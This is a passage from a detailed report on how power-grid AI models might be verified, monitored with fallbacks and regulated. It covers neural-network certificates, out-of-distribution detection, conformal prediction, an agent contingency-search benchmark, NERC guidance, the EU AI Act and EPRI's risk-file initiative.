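| 57 | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 118 | 0.03 | 1.32 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 300 | 0.13 | 2.73 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 793 | 0.01 | 53.0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

A bound of 53 times the nominal voltage gives almost no information about the network. The true worst case is between 0.01 and 53, and the verifier could not narrow that range further in the time allowed. A standard that set its limit on the verified bound could therefore reject a good network because the bound was loose, but it would not accept a bad one, which would be the more dangerous error.

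The penalty made the bounds far more useful, eliminated line overloads on the 57-bus grid, and cut the bound on overloads at least sevenfold on the other three grids. Giraud and colleagues describe this as the first complete verification of all operational constraints for large AC surrogates. They computed a bound for each constraint, but the surrogates did not necessarily satisfy them all. They accept that 0.35 may still be too high for widespread use.

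On the 793-bus grid, training with the penalty took 28.3 hours instead of 19.9. The loads implied by the network's voltages also matched the actual loads less closely, with the average match falling from 89.5% to 84.9% for active power and from 81.7% to 72.0% for reactive power. A certificate for voltage limits does not cover this mismatch, so a standard would need to bound it as well.

*Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) extends verification to graph neural networks, which take the layout of the grid as part of their input. It covers power flow, optimal power flow and cascading failures on grids of 24, 39 and 118 buses. Its method passes a set of possible inputs through the neural network, including uncertainty in the data on connections between buses. The guarantees cover perturbations around given inputs, so they are narrower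 than a bound over the full range of loads.

*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) includes this method in a general verification tool and presents its tests, including one on a 24-bus power flow model, as demonstrations of feasibility. For neural networks too large to analyze exactly, the tool samples inputs and gives a probabilistic guarantee. This lets it handle larger models, but without the certainty that was the reason for preferring verification to testing.

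### Retraining on the points that verification finds

Verification also helps developers improve a network, because the solver returns the input where the network does worst. Developers can compute the right answer for that input with the physical model, add both to the training data and retrain the network. IEEE Power & Energy Magazine recommends repeating this until the network is robust enough.

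*Closing the Loop* (Stiasny, Chevalier and colleagues, 2022) tried a version of this on a model of the proposed North Sea Wind Power Hub, with five wind farms and two converter stations that send power ashore. Oscillations in such a system must die away quickly enough after a disturbance. Engineers measure this with a damping ratio, which had to be at least 3% in this case. The network took four inputs (the active and reactive power settings and two control settings) and predicted the lowest damping ratio after the loss of any one turbine.

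Dangerous and borderline cases were rare. On a test grid of 194,481 points, 81.4% had a damping ratio above 6%, and only 0.72% were within 0.25 percentage points of the 3% limit. The group therefore paused training and used the half-trained network to choose new points in two ways.

In the first method, the group ran a million random inputs through the network, kept those with predictions near the limit, and computed the true damping ratio for 200 of them. In the second, it started from the 16 corners of the four-dimensional input region. Where a corner was clearly stable or unstable, the group used a MILP to find how far from the corner the network's classification stayed the same. It then discarded these certified areas and drew 200 new points from the rest of the region. This method balanced the data less well because it could rule out only about 40% of the region.

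The certificates also covered only the network's predictions. The true damping ratio comes from a simulation with 164 differential states, which was too complex to include in the optimisation, so the group could not bound the network's error over the whole region. This problem is likely to be common in security assessment because the physical calculations are so demanding.

*Neural Decentralized Conditions for Power System Stability Analysis* (2026) describes a more recent loop that doesn't include a proof. Developers draw a validation set, count the counterexamples to a learned stability condition, and retrain the network on these and nearby points until no counterexamples remain. They then check the result on a much larger random sample. The loop may well improve the network, but a final sample with no counterexamples has the same weakness as the 100 tests in the worked example.

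### Cost, coverage and rare worst cases

Critics can first object to the amount of computation required. A network with 150 ReLU units has up to 2^150 combinations of on and off units, and the networks in these studies are small by current standards. Defenders answer that verification happens before deployment, when a few hours matter little, and that developers can make networks easier to verify by removing weak connections. Better formulations also reduce the computation. *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports substantial reductions on large DC problems when bounding how far a surrogate's answer can be from the optimum.

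Another way to reduce the computation is to certify each answer as it is produced. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) concerns surrogates that divide demand among generators at the lowest cost. A primal-dual method predicts both a feasible plan and a lower bound on the best possible cost. The difference between the plan's cost and that bound is the most money the plan can waste. This avoids searching the whole region, but it works only for problems with such a bound.

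Some grid tasks are a poor fit for any of these methods. A verifier can bound a demand forecaster's output but not its error, because weather and the calendar do not fully determine demand. Language-model agents take in free text, which has no obvious equivalent of a numeric range such as 60% to 100%.

A certificate's coverage is a more serious limitation. Venzke and colleagues assumed a fixed topology, so their results don't apply once a line is out. In *On the robustness of machine-learnt proxies for security constrained optimal power flow*, Popli, Davoodi and colleagues found that most published studies of such surrogates use simplified random sampling of loads. This doesn't make the surrogates robust to changes in topology, available generators or power factors (the balance of active and reactive power in a load). Even a flawless certificate would leave out all of these changes if it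 covered only loads.

Developers can verify each topology separately. The 118-bus grid has 186 lines, so at just under five minutes per run, verifying every single-line outage would take about 15 hours on one laptop. Verifying all 17,205 two-line outages would take about 57 days, though the work could be split across many computers. Someone must still decide which events belong in the region, and an operator needs a way to detect when the grid has left it.

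Any errors in the physical model also carry over to the certificate. For example, a certificate based on the DC approximation cannot detect low voltage, because the approximation holds voltages constant. Verifying against the AC equations removes that error, and treating uncertain line data as inputs reduces others. But if the model misrepresents how an inverter behaves in a fault, the bound may be wrong on the real grid. Held-out tests on simulated data have the same weakness, so this is more a reason to use better models and field recordings than to use a pass mark.

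Finally, the worst case may be so rare that it hardly matters. In the worked example, the average violation over uniform demand is only about 0.00035. The certified regions also include combinations of loads that a real grid might never produce. Giraud and colleagues sampled correlated loads, since demand in neighbouring towns tends to rise and fall together, but their bounds cover every combination, including one town at its peak while the next is at its minimum. Some of the gap between tested and verified violations may come from such combinations. A utility that required a low bound over all combinations could reject a useful model for failures that would never happen.

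The MILP method lets engineers exclude some of these states by adding linear constraints on how loads vary together. Engineers can also check whether the worst input the solver returns is plausible, which an average error does not let them do. Grid operators already prepare for unlikely events without weighing their probability, since the N-1 criterion applies no matter how reliable a generator has been.

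## The case for a limited operating range with a fallback

Pass marks and certificates require a model to perform well throughout a chosen set of conditions, but neither helps an operator once the grid leaves those conditions. Some engineers therefore assume that every model will fail somewhere. They would let a utility use a model within a stated operating range, provided that something detects when the grid leaves the range and a fallback (a conventional tool, a rule or a person) takes over. Equipment ratings work in much the same way. A manufacturer states the currents and temperatures that a transformer can withstand, and the utility keeps the transformer within those limits.

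This approach requires less of the model than a guaranteed worst case does, but it depends on the detector and the fallback, which can also fail.

### NERC's four recommendations

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the grids of the United States and much of Canada. Its white paper of November 2024, on AI and machine learning in real-time operations, makes four recommendations of this kind:

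1. The model should defer to a human when an input lies outside the acceptable range.
2. Operators should use the model only for what its developers have tested.
3. The system should warn operators when it receives unfamiliar data.
4. The final decision should stay with the operator.

Suppose developers tested a security-assessment model on one topology, with each load between 60% and 100% of its maximum. If a load reaches 104%, a person assesses the case instead. If the utility takes a line out of service for the summer, every load may still be in range, but operators should stop using the model until someone has tested it on the new topology. The warning is for conditions that nobody thought to list, such as an odd combination of loads that are each within range. The model's output is only advisory, even when the grid is well inside the range.

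Utilities don't have to follow the white paper, because it isn't a reliability standard. NERC appears not to have revised it since. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation for NERC's regional entity in Texas, Dziho (2026) cited no newer guidance and advised companies to fit AI into NERC's existing frameworks. The operator would still review the model's result before any decision.

More detailed rules may come from EPRI, a research institute for the power industry. In August, EPRI (2026) announced SAFERai.power, an initiative to develop a common risk framework covering failure modes, levels of autonomy, guardrails and tiers of use. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* lists NERC and the large American grid operators PJM and MISO among the founding members.

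A utility also has to decide what triggers a handover and who receives it. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) proposes expanding a system's autonomy only where each safety property has a measurable signal, a response fixed in advance and a named person responsible for escalation. For a power flow surrogate, the signal could be the distance between the current operating point and the training data, the response could be a switch to the conventional solver, and the person could be the shift supervisor. The proposal is conceptual and applies to many industries, so a utility would still have to choose the signal and the level that triggers a handover.

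### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Software can check some limits without statistics by comparing each load with its tested minimum and maximum, and breaker positions with a list of tested topologies. These checks are exact, but checking each load separately misses unusual combinations of loads.

Distance-based detectors can catch such combinations. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)],

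where x is the list of inputs, μ is their average in the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the inputs vary and how they vary together. Suppose demand in two neighbouring towns has a correlation of 0.9. If both towns are two standard deviations above their averages, d is about 2.1. If one is two above and the other two below, d is about 8.9, even though neither town's demand is any more unusual by itself. A cut-off of 4 would accept the joint peak and reject the mismatch.

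A single average describes the training data poorly if the data form clusters, such as winter and summer states. The detector can instead measure the distance to the nearest few training states.

Distance from the training data is still an imperfect guide to danger. A large grid has thousands of inputs, and opening one breaker may change only a few of them while rerouting power across a region. Developers can instead measure distance in the neural network's internal features, which give more weight to the inputs that matter for the task. But if an input never varied in training, the neural network may have learned to ignore it, and a state that differs only in that input will then appear close to the training data.

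Ensemble detectors use disagreement as the warning. Developers train M models for the same task, with different starting weights or different samples of the data, and calculate the spread of their answers:

s²(x) = (1/M) Σ_m [f_m(x) − f̄(x)]²,

where f̄ is the average answer. Plentiful data force the models to agree, while in regions without data each one extrapolates in its own way. A forecaster that already averages seven methods, as ERCOT's do, could calculate this spread at almost no extra cost. However, models that share training data can also share a mistake. If none of them has seen a fault fed by inverters, they may all miss it, and the ensemble will show no disagreement.

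Developers usually set the cut-off for either kind of detector so that it rejects a chosen share of familiar states, such as 5%. This fixes the rate of needless rejections but doesn't show how many unfamiliar states the detector will accept. Testers have to create unfamiliar states to measure that, and the result applies only to the kinds they create. For example, a detector that catches nearly every unseen topology may still miss a new type of inverter.

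The choice of scenarios therefore matters as much here as in an out-of-distribution test of the model itself. Testing the detector takes less work, though, because the tester only needs to know that a state is unlike the training data and doesn't have to simulate the right answer.

### Coverage and error on accepted cases

A model with a detector abstains on some inputs. Let a(x) be 1 when it gives an answer and 0 when it abstains. Its coverage C and its error on accepted cases are

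C = E[a(x)] and R_acc = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · a(x)] / C.

A stricter cut-off usually lowers both the share of cases the model answers and its error on those cases, so neither number means much without the other. A model could achieve a very low error by answering only the easiest cases.

Suppose 200 of 10,000 grid states are unlike the training data. The detector rejects 90% of these and 5% of the rest. The model is wrong on 30% of the unlike states and 1% of the others, and these rates stay the same among the states the detector accepts.

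| | Unlike the training data | Others | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| Rejected | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Accepted | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Expected errors among accepted | 6 | 93.1 | 99.1 |
| Error on accepted cases | 30% | 1% | 1.1% |

Without the detector, the model would make 158 errors, a rate of 1.6%. The detector lowers the error rate on accepted cases to 1.1% and keeps 93.3% coverage, but it still accepts 20 unlike states. The model is wrong on 30% of these, and the operator gets no warning about any of the 20. The real error rate on such states could be lower than 30% if the detector accepted them because they resemble the training data, or higher if the detector does not check the feature that causes the model's errors.

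These averages also depend on the weather. If half of all states during a storm were unlike the training data, the error on accepted cases would rise to 3.8% with the same model and detector. For an operator who assesses the grid every 15 minutes, the detector would reject six or seven states a day on average, nearly five of them needlessly. During the storm, it would reject about 46 a day.

### Conformal prediction and its assumption

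Distance and disagreement don't give the probability that an answer is right. Conformal prediction puts an interval around each answer, with a guaranteed minimum chance of containing the truth, and it works with any model. For a surrogate that predicts the flow on a line, the steps are:

1. Set aside n calibration cases that played no part in training.
2. Calculate the size of the model's error on each case, s_i = |y_i − f(x_i)|.
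3. Choose a tolerated failure rate α, and let q̂ be the k-th smallest of these errors, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new input x, report the interval from f(x) − q̂ to f(x) + q̂.

With 999 calibration cases and α = 0.05, q̂ is the 950th smallest error. Suppose q̂ is 12 MW and the line's limit is 500 MW. If the surrogate predicts 480 MW, the interval runs from 468 to 492 MW, so the operator can accept the answer. If it predicts 495 MW, the interval extends to 507 MW, so the surrogate abstains and a solver takes over. The surrogate therefore abstains near a limit, where a small error could change the decision.

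The interval contains the true value with probability at least 1 − α, provided that the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable. This means that changing their order would not change their joint probability. The new error is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1, so the probability that it is among the k smallest is at least k/(n + 1). The formula for k makes this at least 1 − α.

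A new kind of condition breaks this assumption. If losing a line raises the surrogate's typical error to 40 MW, the new error will probably rank near the top of the calibration errors. But q̂ is still 12 MW, because it comes from calibration cases with the line in service, so the "95%" interval might almost never contain the true flow.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is only an average over all cases. If 2% of states are unlike the rest, the intervals could miss the true value in all of them, contain it in 97% of the others, and still achieve 95% coverage overall.

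Developers can partly correct for a change in conditions by giving more weight to calibration cases that are more likely under the new conditions. To do this, they need to know how much more likely each case has become. Weighting also doesn't help with states that are absent from the calibration data.

Adaptive methods avoid this requirement by changing the tolerated failure rate after each prediction:

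α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − e_t),

where e_t is 1 if the last interval missed the truth and 0 if it did not, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. The long-run miss rate then approaches α even if the data are not exchangeable. The correction comes only after errors, however. Take α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, and suppose that a storm produces errors larger than any in the calibration set. The forecaster would give six wrong intervals in a row before α_t fell below zero and the interval became unlimited, which amounts to abstaining.

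Demand forecasts suit this method because the actual demand is known within hours. In security assessment, most contingencies never happen, so their true outcomes are known only if someone runs the simulation that the model was meant to replace.

### A solver as the fallback

A physical solver is the natural fallback for a power flow surrogate. Software inserts the predicted voltages into the power balance equations and calculates the mismatch at each bus, which takes much less time than a full solution. If the mismatch is too large, the solver solves the equations by the usual method, perhaps with the surrogate's prediction as its first guess. A small mismatch is usually good evidence that the prediction is right, but it is weaker evidence near voltage collapse, because voltages far from the solution can still almost satisfy the equations there.

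Falling back to the solver takes time, and the solver's workload rises just when operators are busiest. In the worked example, the solver handles 6.7% of states on average, but it would have to handle 90% during a period, such as a storm, when every state was unlike the training data. A utility with only enough computing power for the average workload would have to wait for answers during the storm. If it keeps enough for the storm, the model still saves time on ordinary days but saves little hardware.

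Fault protection must act too quickly to fall back on a solver or a person. A utility could instead run a conventional relay beside the learned one. If either relay can open the breaker, dependability rises but security falls. If both must agree, the reverse happens.

In security assessment, the solver checks only the contingencies it receives. Suppose a model screens thousands of contingencies and passes on the 80 it ranks as most dangerous. The solver can confirm all 80 without revealing a worse one that the model left out.

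*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language-model agents conduct such a search. The task used a 39-bus test grid with 46 branches, which gives 1,035 possible pairs of simultaneous outages. An agent had two tools for quickly ranking the pairs and could then have a solver check at most 80 of them before reporting the 20 most severe. A hidden evaluator solved all 1,035 pairs and compared the agent's report with the true ranking. The benchmark covered eight operating points and compared the agents with simple scripts, including one that chose the pairs whose branches carried the most load before the outage. The averages were as follows:

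| Method | Pairs checked | Share of the 20 worst pairs checked and reported | Worst pair checked, as a share of the true worst severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script based on branch loading | 80 | 51.9% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 30.0% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3.5 | 80 | 8.1% | 90.3% |
| Random choice | 80 | 7.9% | 93.2% |
| Command-R | 19 | 1.9% | 95.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 28 | 1.3% | 83.0% |

Mylonas and colleagues use the term "false-safe" for an agent's claim that an unsafe case is secure when no calculation supports it. The agents tested rarely, if ever, reported a case without support. A solver check supported 100% of the pairs reported by GPT-5.5, Qwen3.5 and Mistral-Nemo. Command-R's figure was 12.5%, but this seems to reflect missing reports more than unsupported ones, since it submitted a report in only about one run in eight.

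Omissions were far more common. GPT-5.5 left out 14 of the 20 worst pairs on average. It supported everything it did report, so a reviewer who checked its report against the solver would have found no mistake.

The group also defines a false-safe rate, the share of dangerous pairs missing from the solver-supported part of the report. It publishes no values for it, and the pilot would not have been a good test of it. The evaluator counts 52 pairs as dangerous, but a report holds only 20, so even a perfect agent would have a rate of about 62%.

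The pilot is small and uses one topology. It relies on the DC approximation, without voltage limits. GPT-5.5's share of the worst pairs varied widely between operating points. A better agent may well search more thoroughly, but the solver would still check only the pairs the agent chose.

Operators can reduce this risk by having the solver run a fixed list of contingencies whatever the model recommends. They can also audit a random sample of the cases the model dismissed. If an agent checked 80 of the 1,035 pairs and missed 14 of the 20 worst, a random audit of 50 unchecked pairs would have about a 53% chance of finding at least one of those 14.

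### An operator as the fallback

A person can notice things that neither the model nor the solver includes, such as a field crew's report that ice is building up on a line. NERC's recommendations rely on human judgement both when the model defers and when it gives advice.

As models improve, however, operators take over less often and get less practice. The cases that still reach them are unusual, and several may arrive in quick succession during a storm. Regular simulator drills and shifts without the model would help preserve the skill but would take some staff time.

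Operators also need time to understand a case before they can act on it. If an operator needs ten minutes to notice the warning and work out the state of the grid, only 20 of the 30 minutes allowed after a contingency remain to choose and carry out a remedy. The volume of data makes this harder. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) states that about 140 transmission control centres in the United States process data from hundreds of thousands of substations every few seconds. Nobody can analyse that much data by hand, so an operator who takes over also needs conventional software that is running and up to date.

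When the model does give an answer, the operator may simply accept it. The chance that an error gets past both of them is

P(both miss) = P(model misses) × P(operator misses | model misses).

If the model misses 5% of dangerous states and an operator working alone would miss 10%, together they would miss 0.5% only if their failures were independent. If operators who have seen a "safe" label overlook 60% of the states that the model missed, the combined miss rate is 3%. European law requires human oversight of some AI systems, but that requirement doesn't determine the combined miss rate.

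A review that covers only a model's warnings may also miss errors. Dziho's presentation includes a teaching example in which a model labelled 45 buses as normal or at risk of voltage problems. It raised 18 warnings, of which two were false, and missed five of the 21 buses at risk. An operator who investigated only the warnings would discard the two false alarms but would not find the five missed buses, which are among the 27 the model labelled normal.

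No controlled study appears to have measured how often grid operators catch wrong advice from an AI system, so the protection they provide against it is largely an assumption. Utilities could run such a study on their training simulators. They could randomly assign operators to work with or without the model, plant errors in some of its advice, and record how many dangerous states each group missed and how quickly it responded.

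### What the standard would have to set

A standard of this kind would still need an error limit for the cases that the model accepts. It would also have to set limits on four other quantities:

1. The detector's miss rate, which is the share of states unlike the training data that it accepts. This needs a separate limit for each kind of unlikeness, such as extreme load, unseen topology or new equipment.
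2. The abstention rate, both in ordinary operation and under stress. Without a limit, a developer could meet any error target by having the model reject every difficult case.
3. The takeover time, from the warning to a usable answer from the fallback. Testers should measure it while many cases arrive together, and the limit should apply to the slow takeovers as well as the average one.
4. The fallback's performance on the cases that the model rejects. A solver's or operator's record on ordinary days is a poor guide, because the rejected cases include most of the unfamiliar ones.

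The fallback reduces the total number of errors only if its error rate on the rejected states is lower than the model's. In the worked example, the model would have made about 59 errors (8.8%) on the 670 rejected states. A solver that was wrong on 0.5% of them would reduce the total for all 10,000 states from 158 errors to about 102. An operator who was wrong on 20% of them would raise it to about 233, so the utility would make fewer errors using the model without a detector.

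## The case for documented evidence without a common number

A pass mark, a certificate and a limited operating range all depend on numbers that someone has to choose. Supporters of a fourth approach doubt that any committee could choose them well for every model on every grid. They want a standard that requires each user to set a threshold, justify it and document the evidence that the model meets it.

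A 1% error means different things for different models. A security-assessment model that runs every 15 minutes gives 96 answers a day, so it would be wrong about once a day. A learned relay that reads a new window every 5 milliseconds would be wrong twice a second. For a demand forecaster, 1% is the size of errors rather than their frequency. On a grid with 80,000 MW of demand, that is 800 MW, roughly the output of a large power plant.

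The same error can also do more harm on one grid than on another. If a surrogate model misses an overloaded line in a dense urban network, power may still reach customers by other routes, but on a peninsula served by a single line, the same mistake could black out everyone. The harm also depends on whether the model's output is advice, which an operator can question, or a trip signal, which an operator cannot take back.

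EEPower's *Arizona's AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need To Prove* (2026) applies this reasoning to regulation. It argues that drift in a forecasting model leads to a bad power purchase, while drift in a grid-balancing algorithm can cause a bad control action in real time. It adds that technical rules become outdated quickly because AI changes within months and rulemaking takes years. The article appears to come from a supplier to utilities, which would benefit from flexible rules, but the differences it describes between tasks are real.

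### Grid planners already set their own tolerances

North American planners have worked this way for years under MOD-033, a mandatory NERC standard on the physical models they use to study the grid. Those models can be badly wrong. On 10 August 1996, growing oscillations cut off power to millions of customers in western North America, but when engineers replayed the event in their planning models, the simulated grid stayed stable.

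MOD-033-2, which took effect in 2021, requires each planning coordinator (the organisation that studies the future grid in its area) to follow a documented process with four parts:

1. a comparison of its power flow model with the measured state of the grid, at least once every 24 months;
2. a comparison of its dynamic model, which simulates the seconds after a disturbance, with the recorded response to a real local event, also every 24 months if such an event occurs;
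3. guidelines for deciding which differences are unacceptable;
4. guidelines for resolving them.

NERC sets no number for the third part. One coordinator could tolerate a 5% difference in line flow and another 10%, and both would comply if they had written suitable guidelines. The severity of a violation depends on missing parts and missed deadlines, not on the size of the mismatch. NERC has since drafted a revision, MOD-033-3, to deal with the growth of plants that connect through inverters.

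A similar rule for learned models would have the benefit of testing them against the real grid, not only a developer's simulator. But the real event might be a routine fault that resembles the training data. Matching one event is also weaker evidence for a neural network than for a physical model, whose equations still hold when the topology changes.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, developers of learned models must set thresholds in much the same way. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to test it before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. The provider is the organisation that sells the system or puts it into service under its own name, so a utility that builds its own model can be a provider. The Act doesn't specify an error rate or a confidence level, so the provider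 of a security-assessment model might decide in advance that the missed-alarm rate must be below 1%, with 95% confidence.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. The provider must declare in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how this was measured. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in its surroundings, and backup plans count towards this. The resilience requirement presumably covers grid conditions unlike the training data, but the article doesn't prescribe a test for them.

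These duties apply to a grid model only if it is high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists AI systems that providers intend as safety components in the management and operation of electricity supply. According to the Act's preamble, such components directly protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. A learned relay seems to fit this description. A demand forecaster probably doesn't, because operators use it to run the grid and it does not directly protect infrastructure or people. Security assessment falls between the two, since the model warns of danger but leaves the response to a person.

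The European Commission has tried to clarify the boundary in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026), but these are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission explains that failures in electricity supply could endanger lives and disrupt social and economic activity. Its example for digital infrastructure is a system that controls fire alarms in a data centre, which is quite different from a system used in a grid control room. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's reading of the draft, describes the category as a narrow gateway because a system must meet several conditions at once. One is that the provider intends it as a safety component, so a supplier may be able to stay outside the category by selling a tool only as decision support.

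A 2026 amendment further narrows the term "safety component". COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that a system is no longer a safety component if it only assists the user or improves performance, and its failure doesn't endanger health or safety. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* dates this change to 2 August 2028. The change appears to be meant for AI inside regulated products, so its effect on grid software is uncertain.

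The same amendment, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the high-risk duties. It entered into force on 27 July, days before those duties would have begun. They now apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* lists critical infrastructure among those uses. A system already on the market by that date is generally exempt unless its provider changes the design significantly.

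The delay came about partly because technical standards were late, according to the second recital of the amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing these harmonised standards. Once the Commission publishes a reference to one, authorities will presume that a provider who follows it complies with the duties it covers. No harmonised standard on accuracy or robustness appears to have reached that stage. The drafts also cover high-risk AI in every sector, from recruitment to electricity, so they are unlikely to specify a missed-alarm rate for grids.

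Nobody outside the company has to approve the threshold in advance, either, because the Act lets providers of AI for critical infrastructure assess their own compliance. Authorities can later demand the technical file, which must include dated and signed test reports.

### Risk files for utilities

The AI Act leaves open what a good file for a grid model would contain. EPRI intends to define this for utilities through the initiative it announced in August. Its *SAFERai.power* sets out a minimum evidence package, the AI System Risk File, for each important use. The file covers the model's purpose, data origins, capabilities, limitations, test results and conditions for use. It also covers human oversight, monitoring, incidents and the events that should trigger a reassessment.

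Suppliers and utilities would each provide their own evidence, since a sound product can still be unsafe in a particular control room. For example, if a supplier has thoroughly tested a security-assessment model but a utility feeds it breaker positions that are ten minutes old, only the utility's evidence could reveal the problem.

EPRI would sort uses into tiers and require stronger safeguards as the consequences and the system's authority grow. It distinguishes four degrees of autonomy: advisory systems, supervised action, guarded autonomy and exceptional autonomous use. A model that suggests a switching plan would therefore need less evidence than one that carries it out.

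So far EPRI has published a description and a roadmap, but apparently none of the framework's documents. It plans to develop the risk file's structure in the first six months and run pilots in the next six. Version 1.0 should follow in months 13 to 18, and the full assessment toolkit in 2028. If the schedule started with the August announcement, version 1.0 would appear between August 2027 and January 2028, about when the EU's duties begin. The roadmap doesn't mention common performance thresholds.

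EPRI announced more than 25 founding members, including utilities, Microsoft and Nvidia. Each pays between $15,000 and $40,000 a year and contributes about 80 hours of expert time. EPRI says larger fees don't buy more influence, but some of the companies whose products and practices the framework will assess are helping to write it.

### Inventories in America, guidance in Britain

American regulators are still finding out which models utilities use. In August, a legal survey by Mondaq (2026) found that no state utility commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations, and that only Arizona had a formal inquiry. In *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opens formal inquiry* (2026), the Arizona Corporation Commission asks electric, gas and larger water companies how they use AI in areas such as forecasting, storm response and procurement. It plans a workshop before the end of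 the year.

New York went further on 17 September by ordering its utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses within 60 days, along with their policies and procedures, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The commission will judge those procedures against "commonly accepted AI Governance frameworks", which suggests it will review processes more than test scores. Utility Dive mentions no performance threshold in the order. Utilities will then report twice a year, and the commission will use the information to decide what regulation it needs, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026).

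Connecticut may follow. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general and consumer counsel have petitioned for an inquiry into each AI system the utilities use, its safeguards and the level of human oversight. The attorney general said the extent of this use is not public.

Federal rules apply whatever tool a utility uses. If a forecast or recommendation leads a generator to violate a NERC reliability standard, the company can face a penalty, though according to Mondaq it is unclear whether regulators would treat an AI-driven decision like a human one. NERC's cybersecurity standards also require controls on access and changes, which could be hard to satisfy if a model's developer updates it often. NERC's white paper on AI is only advisory, as is Idaho National Laboratory's *COGNITO*, a self-assessment that helps grid operators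 choose AI uses based on their possible consequences.

In 2025, Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, published *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* as good-practice guidance alongside companies' existing legal and licence obligations. Ofgem asks companies to match their governance and risk controls to the potential harm. The guidance does not set a minimum level of accuracy or robustness.

No binding rule in the EU, the United States or Britain appears to set a numerical threshold for how well grid AI must perform on unseen conditions. The EU's AI Act comes closest because it will require providers to have thresholds, but it lets them choose both the numbers and the unseen scenarios. Other standards define extreme events for planners to study but don't specify how accurate a learned model must be on them.

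### Setting a target for each scenario

A duty to choose a threshold doesn't tell a utility how to choose well. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report on joining machine learning to safety engineering, suggests a method. The committee draws most of its examples from vehicles and robots, but a utility could adapt the steps to a grid:

1. Divide the operating range into a catalogue of scenarios, such as ordinary days, extreme cold and the loss of two lines.
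2. For each scenario, measure how the model's accuracy improves as the training data grow, then set a target and estimate how much data it requires.
3. Demand lower error rates in scenarios where mistakes do more harm.
4. Have a separate team collect its own test data and check every scenario, including whether the system recognises unfamiliar inputs.

The second step relies on a learning curve. Suppose a model misses 4% of dangerous states in extreme cold after training on 10,000 simulated cases, and 2% after training on 40,000. If quadrupling the data halves the error again, a target of 1% needs 160,000 cases. The committee describes the target as a trade-off between the cost of data, the error rate and the cost of dealing with errors elsewhere in the system. This is practical, but a developer could also use the cost of data to justify a weak target.

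The committee's proposal for benchmark datasets would limit this. A model would have to keep its total risk below a set tolerance for a whole range of possible conditions. If scenario *s* occurs with probability p_s, the model errs in it at rate e_s, and each error does harm h_s, the requirement can be written as

Σ_s p_s · e_s · h_s ≤ tolerance, for every set of probabilities in the range.

Suppose an error does 100 times as much harm in a storm as on an ordinary day, and the model errs 1% of the time in both. If an ordinary error does 1 unit of harm, the risk is about 0.011 when storms fill 0.1% of hours and about 0.060 when they fill 5%. To keep the risk below 0.02 in both cases while the error rate on ordinary days stays at 1%, the error rate in storms would have to fall to about 0.2%. A single accuracy score would not show this, and the National Academies warn that generalised performance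 metrics are usually not enough to evaluate safety.

The report also recommends tools such as a safety case, in which developers must support every safety claim with evidence and reasoning. Weak steps in an argument are easier to find in a safety case than in a folder of test results. EPRI plans to include safety case templates in version 1.0.

But even careful documentation rests on assumptions that nobody can check before deployment, including that the unfamiliar inputs in the tests are typical of those the model will receive later. The National Academies conclude that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards, partly because their training discounts rare events. A utility could follow every step and still find that its model isn't good enough.

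### What developers could get away with

A developer could choose a lax threshold. When dangerous states are rare, even a model that classifies every state as safe could meet the developer's 99% accuracy target. A reviewer who knows the subject would reject that measure, but self-assessment under the AI Act does not require an outside reviewer to see it before the model goes into use.

Letting suppliers choose their own thresholds also makes products hard to compare, because each supplier can test on different scenarios. Published relay scores are already hard to compare for this reason. *AI systems in the energy sector* makes a similar criticism of an existing risk framework, whose users rate the relevance of many criteria as high, medium or low. The ratings depend on the assessor, which limits comparison between companies, regulators and countries.

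Worse, a developer could choose the threshold after seeing the results. A model with a missed-alarm rate of 3.8% passes if its developer then sets the threshold at 4%. More subtly, a developer could try several reasonable measures and report whichever one the model passes. If a poor model has a 20% chance of passing each of ten measures, and the results are independent, it has about an 89% chance of passing at least one. Article 9 forbids the first practice by requiring thresholds in advance, but a developer could still run an informal test, set a threshold that the model is sure to meet, and then run the official test.

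### Registration, outside review and minimums by tier

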